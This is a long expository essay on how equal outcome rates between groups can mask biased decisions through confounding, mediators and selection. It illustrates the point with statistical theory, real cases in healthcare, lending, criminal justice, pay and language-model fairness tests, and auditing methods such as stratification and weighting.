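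Small samples have an effect similar to that of a tolerance. Suppose a district has 1,000 teachers, half of them with low-level classes. Even if the underlying firing rate is 5.8% for both groups, chance will often produce a gap of two percentage points or more. A standard significance test would miss the true gaps at s = 0.7 and s = 0.9 about half the time. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) makes the same distinction between unfaithful models, which have probability zero, and violations that result from limited samples, which can be quite common.

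Uhler and colleagues measured what share of linear models come close to violating faithfulness when the strength of each arrow is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They counted a model as nearly unfaithful if the correlation between two variables, either overall or after controlling for others, was no stronger than a threshold λ even though the graph did not imply that it was zero. For random graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, almost 100% of models were nearly unfaithful at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001.

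These shares are far too high to use for a rate check. A single weak correlation anywhere in the graph is enough to count, and it may come from a weak arrow without any cancellation. A rate check concerns one correlation. For the three-variable graph of the teacher example, let a be the effect of location on class level, b the effect of location on firing, and c the effect of class level on firing. Uhler and colleagues give the covariance of class level and firing as

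c(1 + a²) + ab,

which is zero when c = −ab/(1 + a²). With a, b and c drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation falls within λ of zero with a probability of about λ itself, so roughly 10% at λ = 0.1 and 1% at λ = 0.01. In many of those models c is small, and there is little bias to hide.

The likelihood of cancellation also depends on the shape of the graph. In a tree-shaped graph, only one route connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel, and Uhler and colleagues found that ruling out weak arrows removed a large part of the near violations. Ruling out weak arrows made hardly any difference in graphs where many routes connect the same two variables. A real decision with several confounders and mediators is more like these graphs.

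### Random tables and path models

One can also generate random data tables and count how many show Simpson's paradox. The statisticians Pavlides and Perlman did this in 2009 for three two-valued variables. Such a table has eight cells (one might hold fired teachers who worked in poor areas and taught low-level classes), and they treated every possible set of eight cell shares as equally likely. Nehmiz (2016), in *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox*, reports that they proved the probability of the paradox is exactly 1 in 60.

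The figure depends on how one draws the shares. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) finds that the paradox becomes rarer the more the method favours cells of similar size, but concludes that it is still common enough to matter.

Pavlides and Perlman counted full reversals, in which the difference between the groups has one direction in both strata and the opposite direction overall. The teacher example doesn't qualify, because class level has opposite effects in poor and rich areas. A table with large differences in both strata and an overall difference of only 0.1 points in the same direction wouldn't qualify either, although it would mislead an auditor just as badly.

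Knaeble and Chan (2023), in *Odds are the sign is right*, used the same random tables but also counted cases where the *adjusted* difference has the opposite sign to the overall one. Their results imply that this happens in about 8% of tables. In about half of all tables, the difference within at least one stratum has the opposite sign to the overall difference.

None of these figures is the probability of a masked effect, but for Pavlides and Perlman's tables we can calculate how often a rate check passes. The two groups' outcome rates are independent, each with a bell-like distribution centred on 50%. They fall within one percentage point of each other in about 2.4% of tables and within five points in about 12%. The adjusted difference is almost never exactly zero in those tables, but it is sometimes small, so 2.4% is an upper limit on how often a one-point check would miss a *sizeable*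 bias.

Path models, which describe linear relationships between continuous variables, give a higher figure. With two predictors and one outcome, a published estimate puts the probability of a reversal at 12.8%. Here a reversal means that a predictor's correlation with the outcome has the opposite sign to its coefficient once the other predictor is in the model. A rough calculation shows why the figure is near one in eight. A reversal requires the correlation to lie between zero and the product of two others: the one between the predictors, and the one between the second predictor and the outcome. If all three correlations are equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, that product has an average size of 1/4, and the first correlation falls in the required range 1/8 of the time. (Some of these combinations are impossible in real data, so this is only an approximation.)

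The figures of 1 in 60 and 1 in 8 differ too much for either to be quoted as the risk in an audit. A random table is also a poor model of an institution. Its outcome rates average 50%, but the district fires about 6% of its teachers. Its four outcome rates are also unrelated to each other. An institution usually applies one rule to everybody, which makes the rates in different strata similar. The link between confounder and group is random in the table too, but real neighbourhoods sort people by income in much the same way from one city to the next. If that sorting offsets a widespread bias, it will do so in many places at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that researchers can divide real data along many dimensions, and each division is another chance for a reversal.

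### A search through survey data

Real data avoid some of these problems. *In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) reports a search for Simpson's paradox in the US General Social Survey, using 119 questions about opinions and 12 ways of grouping respondents, such as by sex, race or religion. This gave 84,118 sensible combinations of two questions and a grouping. The calculation failed for 594 of them. Of the rest, 19 were reversals, or about 1 in 4,400.

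Many of the 19 were noise. Downey points out that if two answers are unrelated, the trend in each group is equally likely to go up or down, so the trends in all three groups will go against the overall trend one time in eight. That estimate is too high because it treats the overall trend as independent of the group trends, when both come from the same respondents. But Downey is right that chance alone can explain a reversal where the relationships are weak.

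A few of the reversals were probably real. Among both men and women, people who pray more are less likely to support a gun law. In the whole sample, they are more likely to support it, because women pray more than men and support the law more. Similarly, support for a law against racial discrimination in house sales rises with income within every racial group but falls with income overall, because white respondents tend to have higher incomes and support the law less.

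Downey's search suggests that full reversals are rare in opinion data. It is weak evidence about masked effects in decisions, because Downey did not count cases where the overall trend was close to zero or where the groups' trends did not all go in the same direction.

An auditor also needs to know how likely a bias is when the rates match. Suppose half of 1,000 districts use a biased firing system, and 14% of the biased systems pass an equal-rates check because confounding happens to cancel the bias. If the other 500 systems have neither bias nor confounding, they all pass, and 70 of the 570 systems that pass (12%) are biased. But if those 500 are unbiased and confounded, most of them will fail. If only 14% of them pass, 70 of the 140 systems that pass are biased, which is half, the same proportion as before the check. So where confounding is widespread, equal rates may be weak evidence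 of fairness even though cancellation is uncommon.

### Steering towards equal rates

The zero-probability theorem assumes that the parameters come from a smooth distribution, as if nobody had chosen them to produce a particular result. That assumption fails when someone sets one parameter in response to the others. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room stays at the same temperature. The two effects cancel exactly because the thermostat is designed to keep the temperature constant.

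Deliberate balancing can do the same to a rate check. Suppose the district adjusts the firing rate for high-level classes in rich areas until the overall rates match, and leaves the other three rates alone. The required rate is 0.23/s − 0.22:

| s | Required firing rate | Overall rate, both groups | Hidden average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10.9% | 8.2% | 6.6 points |
| 0.8 | 6.75% | 5.8% | 8.6 points |
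| 0.9 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 10.2 points |

The gap is now zero for every value of s in the table. This adjustment produces the 6.75% at s = 0.8, so that figure is not the coincidence it seemed to be.

Cancellation can arise without anyone adjusting the rates directly. A vendor might build several versions of a system and sell the first one that passes a check for equal outcome rates. If each version independently had a 14% chance of passing by luck, at least one of ten would pass 78% of the time. Cancellation would then be much more common among the systems in use than among all the systems built, because vendors would sell only versions that passed.

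## Hidden differences in real records

Several studies of real records have found large, opposing differences behind a small gap between groups. The offsetting factor is usually a mediator or how people came to be in the records, seldom a confounder as simple as a school's location. Some of the hidden differences do not come from biased decisions.

### Deaths in intensive care

Plečko and colleagues studied 1,035,890 patients who entered intensive care at 181 Australian hospitals between 2018 and 2024. Of the 38,736 Indigenous patients, 7.9% died in hospital, compared with 7.5% of non-Indigenous patients. The researchers also studied 38,844 patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, where 6.9% of African-American patients and 7.7% of white patients died. Comparing death rates would show a slight disadvantage for the minority in Australia and an advantage for the minority in the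 United States.

The formula for direct, indirect and spurious parts gives a different picture. The figures are percentage points:

| Majority death rate minus minority death rate | Confounded | Indirect | Direct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | +1.8 | −2.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| United States | +1.1 | −1.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

A positive figure means the minority died less often. The two gaps have opposite signs, but each part has the same sign in both countries.

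The confounded part comes mainly from age. Minority patients were younger on average in both places, by 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 years in Boston. The Australian records also include the socio-economic status of each patient's postcode. Indigenous patients tended to live in poorer areas, which raised their risk and partly offset the effect of their younger age within the confounded part.

Prior health and the reason for admission explain the indirect part. Among patients of similar age, Indigenous Australians were frailer and more severely ill, and African Americans had more chronic disease. Both groups were also more likely to be admitted unplanned and for a medical reason rather than for surgery, and such admissions have a higher risk of death.

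These parts imply a much larger effect than the Australian gap suggests. Under the model, 5.7% of the Indigenous patients would have died if they had been non-Indigenous but had the same age, sex and socio-economic status. This figure is the non-Indigenous death rate of 7.5% minus the confounded 1.8 points. In fact, 7.9% died, and the difference of 2.2 points amounts to about 850 of the 3,064 deaths among Indigenous patients. In Boston, the same calculation gives a net effect of 0.3 points against African-American patients, although their death rate was lower.

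Age is a less straightforward confounder here than location is in the teacher example. Plečko and colleagues think minority patients are younger mostly because chronic illness and poor access to primary care bring them to intensive care earlier in life. If so, the link between ethnicity and age comes partly from how patients enter the records, and the survival advantage minority patients get from being younger is a result of disadvantage. The researchers warn against treating the sign of an effect as evidence for or against discrimination.

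The same warning applies to the direct part, which favours the minority. The researchers attribute it to extra admissions for preventable, less severe conditions. If they are right, the survival advantage should be largest where minority patients are most over-represented. Indigenous Australians were most over-represented among medical admissions, where the survival advantage was also concentrated. They were 79% more likely than others to be admitted after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age group and admission type, the correlation between over-representation and the survival advantage was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68).

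Two other findings fit this account. In both countries, minority patients who survived were more likely to return to intensive care. The pattern also appeared in two populations with very different ancestry, mainly among medical admissions, and a biological explanation would have to account for both facts. However, the correlation is only moderate, and the researchers did not know how common each disease was in the population.

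A patient's death isn't someone's decision, so this example doesn't show biased decisions the way the teacher example does. According to the researchers, similar death rates hide unequal health and health care before admission. The figures don't rule out unequal treatment inside the intensive care unit.

### Home loans

In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) examined 466,566 home-loan records from Washington State in 2016. The acceptance rate was only half a percentage point higher for non-Asian applicants than for Asian applicants. The researchers estimated that the direct effect favoured non-Asian applicants by 3 points, but that an indirect effect of 0.9 points and a spurious effect of 1.7 points favoured Asian applicants and offset nearly all of it.

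(The three parts add up to 0.4 because of rounding. The paper's equation subtracts the indirect and spurious terms, but its figures match the observed gaps only if one adds them.)

The supposed confounders here are the type of loan, the type of property, whether the owner will live there, and the applicant's sex, but none of these causes a person's race. If race influences what kind of home and loan people apply for, loan and property type are mediators, like the applicant's income and the size of the loan. The average effect of race would then be close to the half-point gap, and the equal rates would hide only a direct effect.

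Even the direct effect may not be discrimination. The analysis leaves out credit history and existing debts, which lenders consider and which may differ between the groups. The 3 points could therefore come at least partly from legitimate reasons for rejection. The researchers acknowledge that their simple graph is a limitation.

The estimated effect also varied between applicants. Kohankhaki and colleagues sorted them into four groups by the size of the direct effect. Where this effect was above 7 points, the raw gap in acceptance was 8 points in favour of non-Asian applicants. Where it was close to zero, the raw gap was 1 point in favour of Asian applicants. If lenders did discriminate, they discriminated much more against some Asian applicants than others, and the overall comparison could not show this.

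### Death sentences in Florida

A much older case has become a standard textbook example of Simpson's paradox. Radelet (1981), in *Racial Characteristics and the Imposition of the Death-Penalty*, studied murder indictments in 20 Florida counties in 1976 and 1977. For the 326 defendants who had killed strangers, the results were:

| | Death sentences, white defendants | Death sentences, Black defendants |
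|---|---|---|
| White victim | 19 of 151 (12.6%) | 11 of 63 (17.5%) |
| Black victim | 0 of 9 (0%) | 6 of 103 (5.8%) |
| All | 19 of 160 (11.9%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |

Overall, white defendants were slightly more likely than Black defendants to receive a death sentence. Yet Black defendants were more likely to receive one whether the victim was white or Black. The overall rates hid this because most killers were the same race as their victims, and courts imposed death far less often for killing a Black person. Using the adjustment formula to account for the victim's race gives death sentence rates of 8.3% for white defendants and 13.5% for Black defendants.

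Whether this adjustment measures the average effect depends on what "race" means, as in the Berkeley admissions. A defendant's race influences where he lives and whom he meets, and therefore whom he is likely to kill. If "race" includes these influences, the victim's race is a mediator, and the average effect of the defendant's race is the small overall difference. If "race" means only the race that a jury sees in court, the victim's race was already fixed and is a confounder.

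These data are only weak evidence that courts treated Black defendants more harshly. Only nine white defendants had killed a Black person. Even if their risk of a death sentence had been 5.8%, the same as for Black defendants in such cases, there was a more than 50% chance that none of the nine would be sentenced to death. The 5-point difference in cases with white victims could also be due to chance.

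The evidence for an effect of the *victim's* race is stronger. Courts imposed the death penalty in 30 of the 214 cases with a white victim (14%) and 6 of the 112 with a Black victim (5%), a difference that chance would rarely produce. An auditor who grouped cases only by the defendant's race would miss this difference. Executions showed the same pattern. Over the period studied, 56% of homicide victims in Florida were white, but 72% of executions were for killing white victims, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds Disparities in Race, Gender, and Geography in Florida Executions*.

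Courts see only the cases that prosecutors bring, as prosecutors describe them. In *Race and Prosecutorial Discretion in Homicide Cases*, Radelet and Pierce compared how police and prosecutors classified the circumstances of killings by 1,017 Florida defendants. Prosecutors were most likely to "upgrade" a case, describing the circumstances as more serious than the police had, when a Black person was accused of killing a white person. When the victim was white and prosecutors offered no plea bargain, upgrading made a death sentence significantly more likely.

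Comparing defendants whose cases look equally serious in court records could therefore hide this bias, because prosecutors helped determine how serious the cases look. An auditor would also need the police classification.

Prosecutors can also create the offset themselves. *Prosecutorial Discretion in Requesting the Death Penalty* describes how prosecutors sought the death penalty more often when Black defendants had killed white people, which raised the overall rate for Black defendants, and less often when they had killed Black people, which lowered it. They sought it for killings of Black people only when those killings were more aggravated than killings of white people. The lower rate therefore suggests that prosecutors took Black victims' deaths less seriously, but it also makes their treatment of Black defendants look more even.

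### Police records that begin with a stop

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that police records can hide racial bias in what happens after a stop, such as the use of force, because they leave out people who weren't stopped.

For example, suppose officers see 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people, and 100 in each group behave in a seriously suspicious way. Officers stop all 200 and use force against 30 of the Black people and 20 of the white people. They also stop 100 Black people for trivial reasons and use force against 10 of them. Officers therefore use force in 20% of stops for both groups (40 of 200 and 20 of 100), although they use force against twice as many Black people as white people.

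Selection causes the offset, as in the earlier example of a firm biased in both hiring and promotion. Here, the hidden bias is in two decisions, whether to stop someone and whether to use force.

Knox and colleagues applied their argument to records of stops in New York, which the economist Roland Fryer had used to study police use of force. They had no data on people whom officers did not stop, so they calculated upper and lower bounds on the effect of race, assuming a given amount of bias in stops. They concluded that the traditional method can severely underestimate biased policing or, in the words of the abstract of *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, "mask discrimination entirely".

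The sizes of their estimates are less secure than the argument. An *Erratum* corrects a sentence that said the estimate for pushing Hispanic people against a wall was eleven times larger than the traditional one. A *Corrigendum* concerns the assumed amount of bias in stops, which the bounds in the main table depend on.

Other researchers replied that the right method depends on the question. One question is whether officers use more force against Black people *in similar stops*. Researchers can answer this from stop records if the records describe everything that influenced both the stop and the use of force. In the example, comparing only the serious stops gives rates of 30% and 20%, which reveals the bias. Another question is how much force people experience because of their race. This includes force in stops that would not have happened if the person had been white, so answering it requires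 information about people whom officers saw but did not stop. Some of these researchers suggest getting that information from outside sources.

Knox and colleagues doubt that stop records are detailed enough even for the narrower question. If officers need less reason to stop a Black person, stops with the same recorded details may differ in how suspicious the person's behaviour was.

### Pay gaps where few low-paid women work

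Women's pay is close to men's in some countries where relatively few women have jobs. *Unequal Pay or Unequal Employment?* (2008), by Claudia Olivetti and Barbara Petrongolo, examines this pattern across the United States and countries of the European Union. Pay statistics include only people who work. If women who would earn low wages are the most likely to stay out of work, the women in the statistics earn more than women in general would.

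Suppose half of all men earn 20 an hour and half earn 10, and equally qualified women earn 10% less, or 18 and 9. If everyone works, men average 15 and women 13.50. If half of the lower-paid women leave work, the remaining women average exactly 15, the same as men, even though each still earns 10% less than an equally qualified man.

Olivetti and Petrongolo estimated what people without jobs would have earned, for instance from their wages in other years or their education and experience. Including these estimates increased the measured pay gap in most countries. The increase was small in the United States, the United Kingdom and most of northern and central Europe, but considerable in southern Europe, where far fewer women than men had jobs. Selection into employment explained more than half of the correlation between countries' pay gaps and employment gaps.

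Selection offsets and hides a gap in potential wages. That gap may come from discrimination by employers, differences in experience or occupation, or both. Employers' records of current staff are not enough to separate these causes, and they also leave out the women who never took a job.

### Real teacher evaluations

IMPACT, a teacher evaluation system that the public school district in Washington DC introduced in 2009, is the closest real counterpart to the teacher-firing example. It combines classroom observations with other measures, including student test results for some teachers, and the district dismisses teachers who get the lowest rating. Binkytė and colleagues mention it as an example of a discriminatory system and cite a 2015 commentary by Kimberly Quick of the Century Foundation, *The unfair effects of IMPACT on teachers with the toughest jobs*.

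Quick complains, as the title indicates, that the system is harder on teachers in difficult schools. In the invented example, however, the system fires far more teachers in *rich* areas, which hides the penalty for low-level classes. If a real system penalises both low-level classes and poor schools, confounding will exaggerate the effect of class level instead of hiding it.

Swapping the two areas' firing rates in the example shows this. Poor areas have 4,000 of the 5,000 teachers with low-level classes, and the system would then fire 25% of those 4,000. Overall, it would fire 20.2% of teachers with low-level classes and 2.95% of those with high-level classes. The average effect would still be 8.6 percentage points, but the rate gap would be 17.25 points, twice as large.

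Studies of classroom observations support the first half of this picture, that class level affects ratings. In *Classroom Composition and Measured Teacher Performance*, Matthew Steinberg and Rachel Garrett (2016) used data from a large American project that had assigned some teachers to classes at random. Teachers received better observation scores when their students started the year with higher achievement, even after allowing for differences in the teachers' ability. The effect was stronger in English than in mathematics. The invented example assumes this kind of effect, though the researchers studied scores and not dismissals.

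In *What Explains the Race Gap in Teacher Performance Ratings?*, Steinberg and Sartain (2021) found that Black teachers in Chicago received lower observation scores than white teachers. Differences between the schools where they worked explained most of the gap, and differences between classrooms in the same school explained the rest. Here the school and classroom produce a visible gap instead of hiding one. They are mediators if a teacher's race influences where she works, for example because of where she grew up or which schools offer her a job.

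None of these studies shows the pattern in the invented example, where equal dismissal rates hide an effect of class level. A researcher looking for it would need dismissals broken down by both the class's initial level and the school's neighbourhood. The studies do make one part of the example less plausible, since teachers in disadvantaged schools tend to get worse ratings, not better ones.

### Fairness benchmarks

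Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi compared the raw rate gap with seven causal estimates on four public datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods. The raw gap overstated discrimination in three of them: records of crime in US communities, the COMPAS data on 5,915 people, and records of 1,000 German loan applicants. The only exception was one matching method on the German data. This overstatement is the opposite of the error in their own teacher example.

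Binkytė and colleagues measured the distortion from confounders in the communities, COMPAS, Boston house-price and Dutch census data. Single confounders made little difference, but the combined distortion was larger. In the Dutch data it was large enough to "cancel out" the gap between men's and women's occupations. This seems to mean that confounding could explain the entire gap, so sex would have almost no average effect on occupation. If so, someone who looked only at the raw gap could infer a bias that doesn't exist.

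Adjusting for the wrong variable distorted the results more. Binkytė and colleagues report that controlling for a collider, such as economic status in the Dutch data or unemployment in the communities data, could reverse the apparent direction of discrimination.

All these results depend on causal graphs that may be wrong. Algorithms inferred the graphs for the confounder tests from data, and Binkytė and colleagues do not claim that the graphs are correct. The COMPAS graph shows age as a possible confounder, but they treat age as a collider when they discuss the results.

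### Gender in online biographies

With a language model, researchers can sometimes change the attribute itself and observe the effect. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, used nearly 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained models to predict each person's occupation from the text with the job title removed, and compared two measures for each occupation. The group gap is the difference between how often a model correctly identifies women and men in that occupation. The swap gap is the difference in that rate when the same biographies are given female and then male names and pronouns.

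The two gaps differed for most occupations, and the swap gap was nearly always closer to zero. Comparing rates would therefore usually overstate the effect of explicit gender words. For a few occupations, including DJs and pastors in one model, the two gaps had opposite signs.

A simpler model, which only counts words, shows how this happens. It correctly identified female architects, film-makers and pastors more often than male ones. But the female words in the women's biographies counted *against* these occupations, and other words more than made up for the penalty. If those other words had helped slightly less, the model would have correctly identified both sexes equally often, and the equal rates would have completely hidden the penalty.

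The swap gap measures a real effect of gender words on a model's decisions and requires no assumptions about confounders. The offsetting factor is harder to classify. Gender may influence how people describe their work, which would make the rest of the text a mediator. The women who become architects and have an online biography may also differ from the men who do, which would be selection. The swap gap misses a model's reaction to less obvious signs of gender. When Chen and colleagues made the simple model ignore all the listed gender words, the swap gap was zero for every occupation, but most group gaps remained.

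### Language models and ambiguous questions

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found opposite effects that nearly canceled out when averaged. They trained three small language models, released in 2023 and 2024, to give less biased answers about gender. They then tested whether this training affected the models' answers about other traits, such as age, disability and physical appearance.

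The test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous: they mention two people but don't give enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is a neutral one such as "unknown". The other half include the missing information, and the correct answer is one of the people. Across all questions, accuracy rose for every trait in every model. In five cases, however, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by a statistically significant amount:

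| Model and trait | Ambiguous | Clear | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, physical appearance | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sexual orientation | −5.6 | +12.6 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, disability | −4.0 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
| Mistral 7B, physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, physical appearance | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. (The significance levels for Qwen deserve some caution, since one of its printed p-values is 1.611 and no p-value can exceed 1.)

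Each model answered the same questions before and after training, with equal numbers of both kinds, so the overall change is the average of a loss and a larger gain. Paraschou and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, but it is neither a full reversal nor confounding. It resembles the case of the advertiser who favours women in one half of the audience and men in the other, except that it compares two versions of a model instead of two groups of people.

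It is also unclear how much of the hidden loss is bias. A model that answers an ambiguous question wrongly has named one of the two people without good reason, but accuracy doesn't show whether it named the person the stereotype suggests. Training may have caused the pattern by making the models more willing to name someone in questions about appearance. That would help on clear questions and hurt on ambiguous ones, whichever person the models named.

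### How often this happens

These cases show that offsetting differences occur in real records, including very large ones. They are weak evidence of how common such differences are, because researchers and textbook authors choose cases that are surprising or instructive. Many other datasets with a small gap may have no offsetting differences behind it, and few people would publish that result.

The rates in these cases are also seldom exactly equal. The gap was 1.6 percentage points in Florida and 0.4 in Australia, where it was still statistically significant because the sample was so large. Whether an auditor would have passed either case depends on how large a gap the auditor allows.

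Some of the studies do contain counts, but of other things. Paraschou and colleagues tested three models, each on nine traits besides the one they trained for, so the five cases in which an average hid a loss are 5 of 27, or about one in five. That count comes from one benchmark and one kind of training. In three of the four datasets that Makhlouf and colleagues tested, the raw gap exaggerated discrimination. Four datasets are too few for a general rate, and researchers use these datasets because they have visible gaps, which makes hidden bias less likely to turn up.

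*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) comes closest to a systematic survey. It covers 14 fairness datasets from areas such as lending, criminal justice and university admissions, and checks each for three kinds of measurement problem. Every dataset had at least one, and about 60% had all three. These problems can make a fairness measure misleading, but their frequency is not an estimate of how often bias is hidden.

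No study appears to have counted how often a process that passes a rate check turns out to be biased. Such a count would require examining the underlying records for every audit in some area that found roughly equal rates. Published audit results would not be enough because they can leave out the possible confounders and mediators. For example, the summary that New York City requires for hiring tools does not have to include any of them.

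## Checks that can find a hidden bias, and what they require

Comparing firing rates separately in poor and rich areas exposes the bias in the teacher-firing example, although Makhlouf and colleagues claim that no fairness notion based only on correlation can detect it. This comparison tests conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates between groups within each value of a chosen factor. Carey and Wu class both conditional statistical parity and statistical parity as purely statistical measures.

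The auditor needs causal knowledge to choose location as the factor to hold constant. A district's records might also list each teacher's subject, age, union membership and end-of-year rating, and the auditor can't tell from the numbers alone which of these to hold constant. An auditor who doesn't know which factors are confounders must find a way to set the group attribute directly.

### Comparing groups within strata

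Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, recommend a version of this comparison, called conditional demographic disparity, as basic statistical evidence in European discrimination cases. It starts from the outcome instead of the group. For the teachers, the auditor works out what share of the fired teachers, and what share of the retained ones, had low-level classes:

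| | Fired teachers who had low-level classes | Retained teachers who had low-level classes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor areas | 40 of 60 (67%) | 3,960 of 4,940 (80%) |
| Rich areas | 250 of 520 (48%) | 750 of 4,480 (17%) |
| Whole district | 290 of 580 (50%) | 4,710 of 9,420 (50%) |

A group faces a disparity if it makes up a larger share of the fired than of the retained. The bottom row shows no disparity, but the row for rich areas shows a large one.

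Wachter and colleagues average the shares across strata, weighting each stratum by its size, to get one figure for the whole system. The two areas are equally large, so on average teachers with low-level classes make up 57% of the fired and 48% of the retained. In Berkeley's six largest departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. The weighted averages across departments are 40% and 42%.

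This average can also hide a bias. If only 30% of the teachers worked in rich areas, the average would be 61% for both the fired and the retained, even though a low-level class would still raise the risk of dismissal by 4.8 percentage points on average. Dismissals are so rare in poor areas that a 1-point difference in risk there has a large effect on the makeup of the fired group. An auditor should therefore look at each stratum before averaging.

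Testing more strata makes false alarms more likely. If an unbiased system has 20 strata and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Wachter and colleagues advise testing a group on its own only if there was reason to suspect bias before anyone saw the figures, and otherwise using the average. This approach reduces false alarms but lets opposite effects cancel out again. They leave it to courts and regulators to choose the factors and decide how much disparity is too much.

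### Weighting

The adjustment formula averages the differences between groups across strata. Weighting gives the same answer by making each group resemble the whole population. It weights each person by 1 divided by the probability that someone in their stratum has their attribute value.

In poor areas 80% of classes are low-level, so a teacher with a low-level class counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 teachers. In rich areas 20% are low-level, so such a teacher counts as 5. The weighted number of dismissals among teachers with low-level classes is

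40 × 1.25 + 250 × 5 = 1,300,

out of a weighted total of 10,000, or 13%. For high-level classes it is 20 × 5 + 270 × 1.25 = 437.5, or about 4.4%. These are the rates that the adjustment formula gave.

Weighting is useful when there are many confounders. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 strata, most of which will be nearly empty in a district of ordinary size. Weighting instead uses a statistical model to estimate one probability for each person from all ten factors. Matching, another common method, pairs each person with a similar person from the other group. All these methods require a record of every confounder for every person, and weighting also requires a correct model of the probabilities.

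The weights can become very large. In Nabi and Shpitser's hiring rule, only 1% of women have a conviction, so the one woman who is hired despite a conviction counts as 100 people. She contributes 0.5 percentage points of the 3.5% adjusted hiring rate for people with convictions, so the estimate would have been 3% if the employer had rejected her.

### Small strata and empty ones

Most districts have far fewer than 10,000 teachers. With 400, the example's probabilities give these expected numbers of dismissals:

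| | Low-level class | High-level class |
|---|---|---|
| Poor areas | 1.6 of 160 | 0.8 of 40 |
| Rich areas | 10 of 40 | 10.8 of 160 |

The evidence of bias now depends mainly on about ten dismissals among 40 teachers. If the system dismisses exactly ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying dismissal rate runs from 14% to 40%. The adjusted difference of 8.6 points has a margin of error of about 7 points.

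An auditor would still usually notice the problem in rich areas. The reversal in poor areas would be very hard to see, because there is a 45% chance that the system fires none of the 40 teachers with high-level classes there. Pooling several years of records would help if the system had not changed during those years.

Some strata may contain only one group. Suppose rich areas have no low-level classes. The auditor then can't observe how often the system would fire a teacher with a low-level class in a rich area, however many records there are. The auditor can report on poor areas alone, where a low-level class lowers the risk of being fired by 1 point, but this leaves out the rich areas, where the bias is.

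If a simple regression fills the gap by assuming that class level has the same effect everywhere, it will apply the 1-point advantage to rich areas too and predict a firing rate of 5.75% there instead of 25%. The auditor would then conclude that the system slightly favours teachers with low-level classes.

It is safer to assume only that the missing rate is between 0% and 100%. The system would then fire between 0.5% and 50.5% of teachers if all had low-level classes, compared with 4.4% if all had high-level classes. The average effect of low-level classes is therefore between −3.9 and +46.1 percentage points, so we can't tell from the records whether they raise or lower the firing rate.

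### Adjusting for the wrong factor

Recording more factors does not solve the problem if the auditor adjusts for all of them. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect, and adjusting for a collider can create a difference where there is no bias, as at the second college. A factor can also be biased itself. Suppose the district fires teachers because of a performance score, and teachers lose points for having low-level classes. Teachers with the same score would face the same risk of dismissal, so comparing them would hide the bias.

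*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) studies this error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. Ayres illustrated it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case from 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which kept out most Black employees and had little to do with performance at work. Comparing only Black and white employees with the same education would have hidden the effect of the rule the court was examining. Similarly, an analysis of redlining that compared borrowers in the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because banks used the neighbourhood to discriminate.

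Jung and colleagues propose controlling for one thing only, the risk that the decision is supposed to address. They tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they believe is carrying a weapon, and they frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers used frisks from the first two years to estimate how likely each person stopped in the last two years was to be armed. They then compared people with equal estimated risk:

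| Controlling for | Odds of a frisk, Black and Hispanic people compared with white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times as high |
| All recorded factors | About 1.2 times as high |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About twice as high |

Controlling for every recorded factor nearly removed the disparity. These factors included "furtive movements", which officers noted more often for some races than others but which hardly predicted whether someone had a weapon. The raw comparison also understated the disparity, because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people). This is a partial version of the offset in the teacher example.

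The risk-adjusted figure does not measure the effect of race on the decision, and Jung and colleagues don't claim it does. They created artificial data in which officers ignored race but responded to factors linked to race and irrelevant to risk. The risk-adjusted odds were still 1.6 to 1.7 times as high, while the regression with all the controls correctly found no direct use of race. Before choosing the controls, an auditor should decide whether to measure direct use of race or racial disparities among people of similar risk.

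Adjusting for risk requires a clear purpose for the decision and a trustworthy record of the result. For a weapons search, the result is simply whether the search found a weapon. A school district would need a measure of teaching quality that didn't depend on the level of the class, which is harder to obtain.

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs only the results of favourable decisions. If a bank demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the Black applicants who get loans should repay them more often. But the test can indicate bias where there is none. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A bank that lends to everyone above 90% treats both groups alike, but its Black borrowers repay more often.

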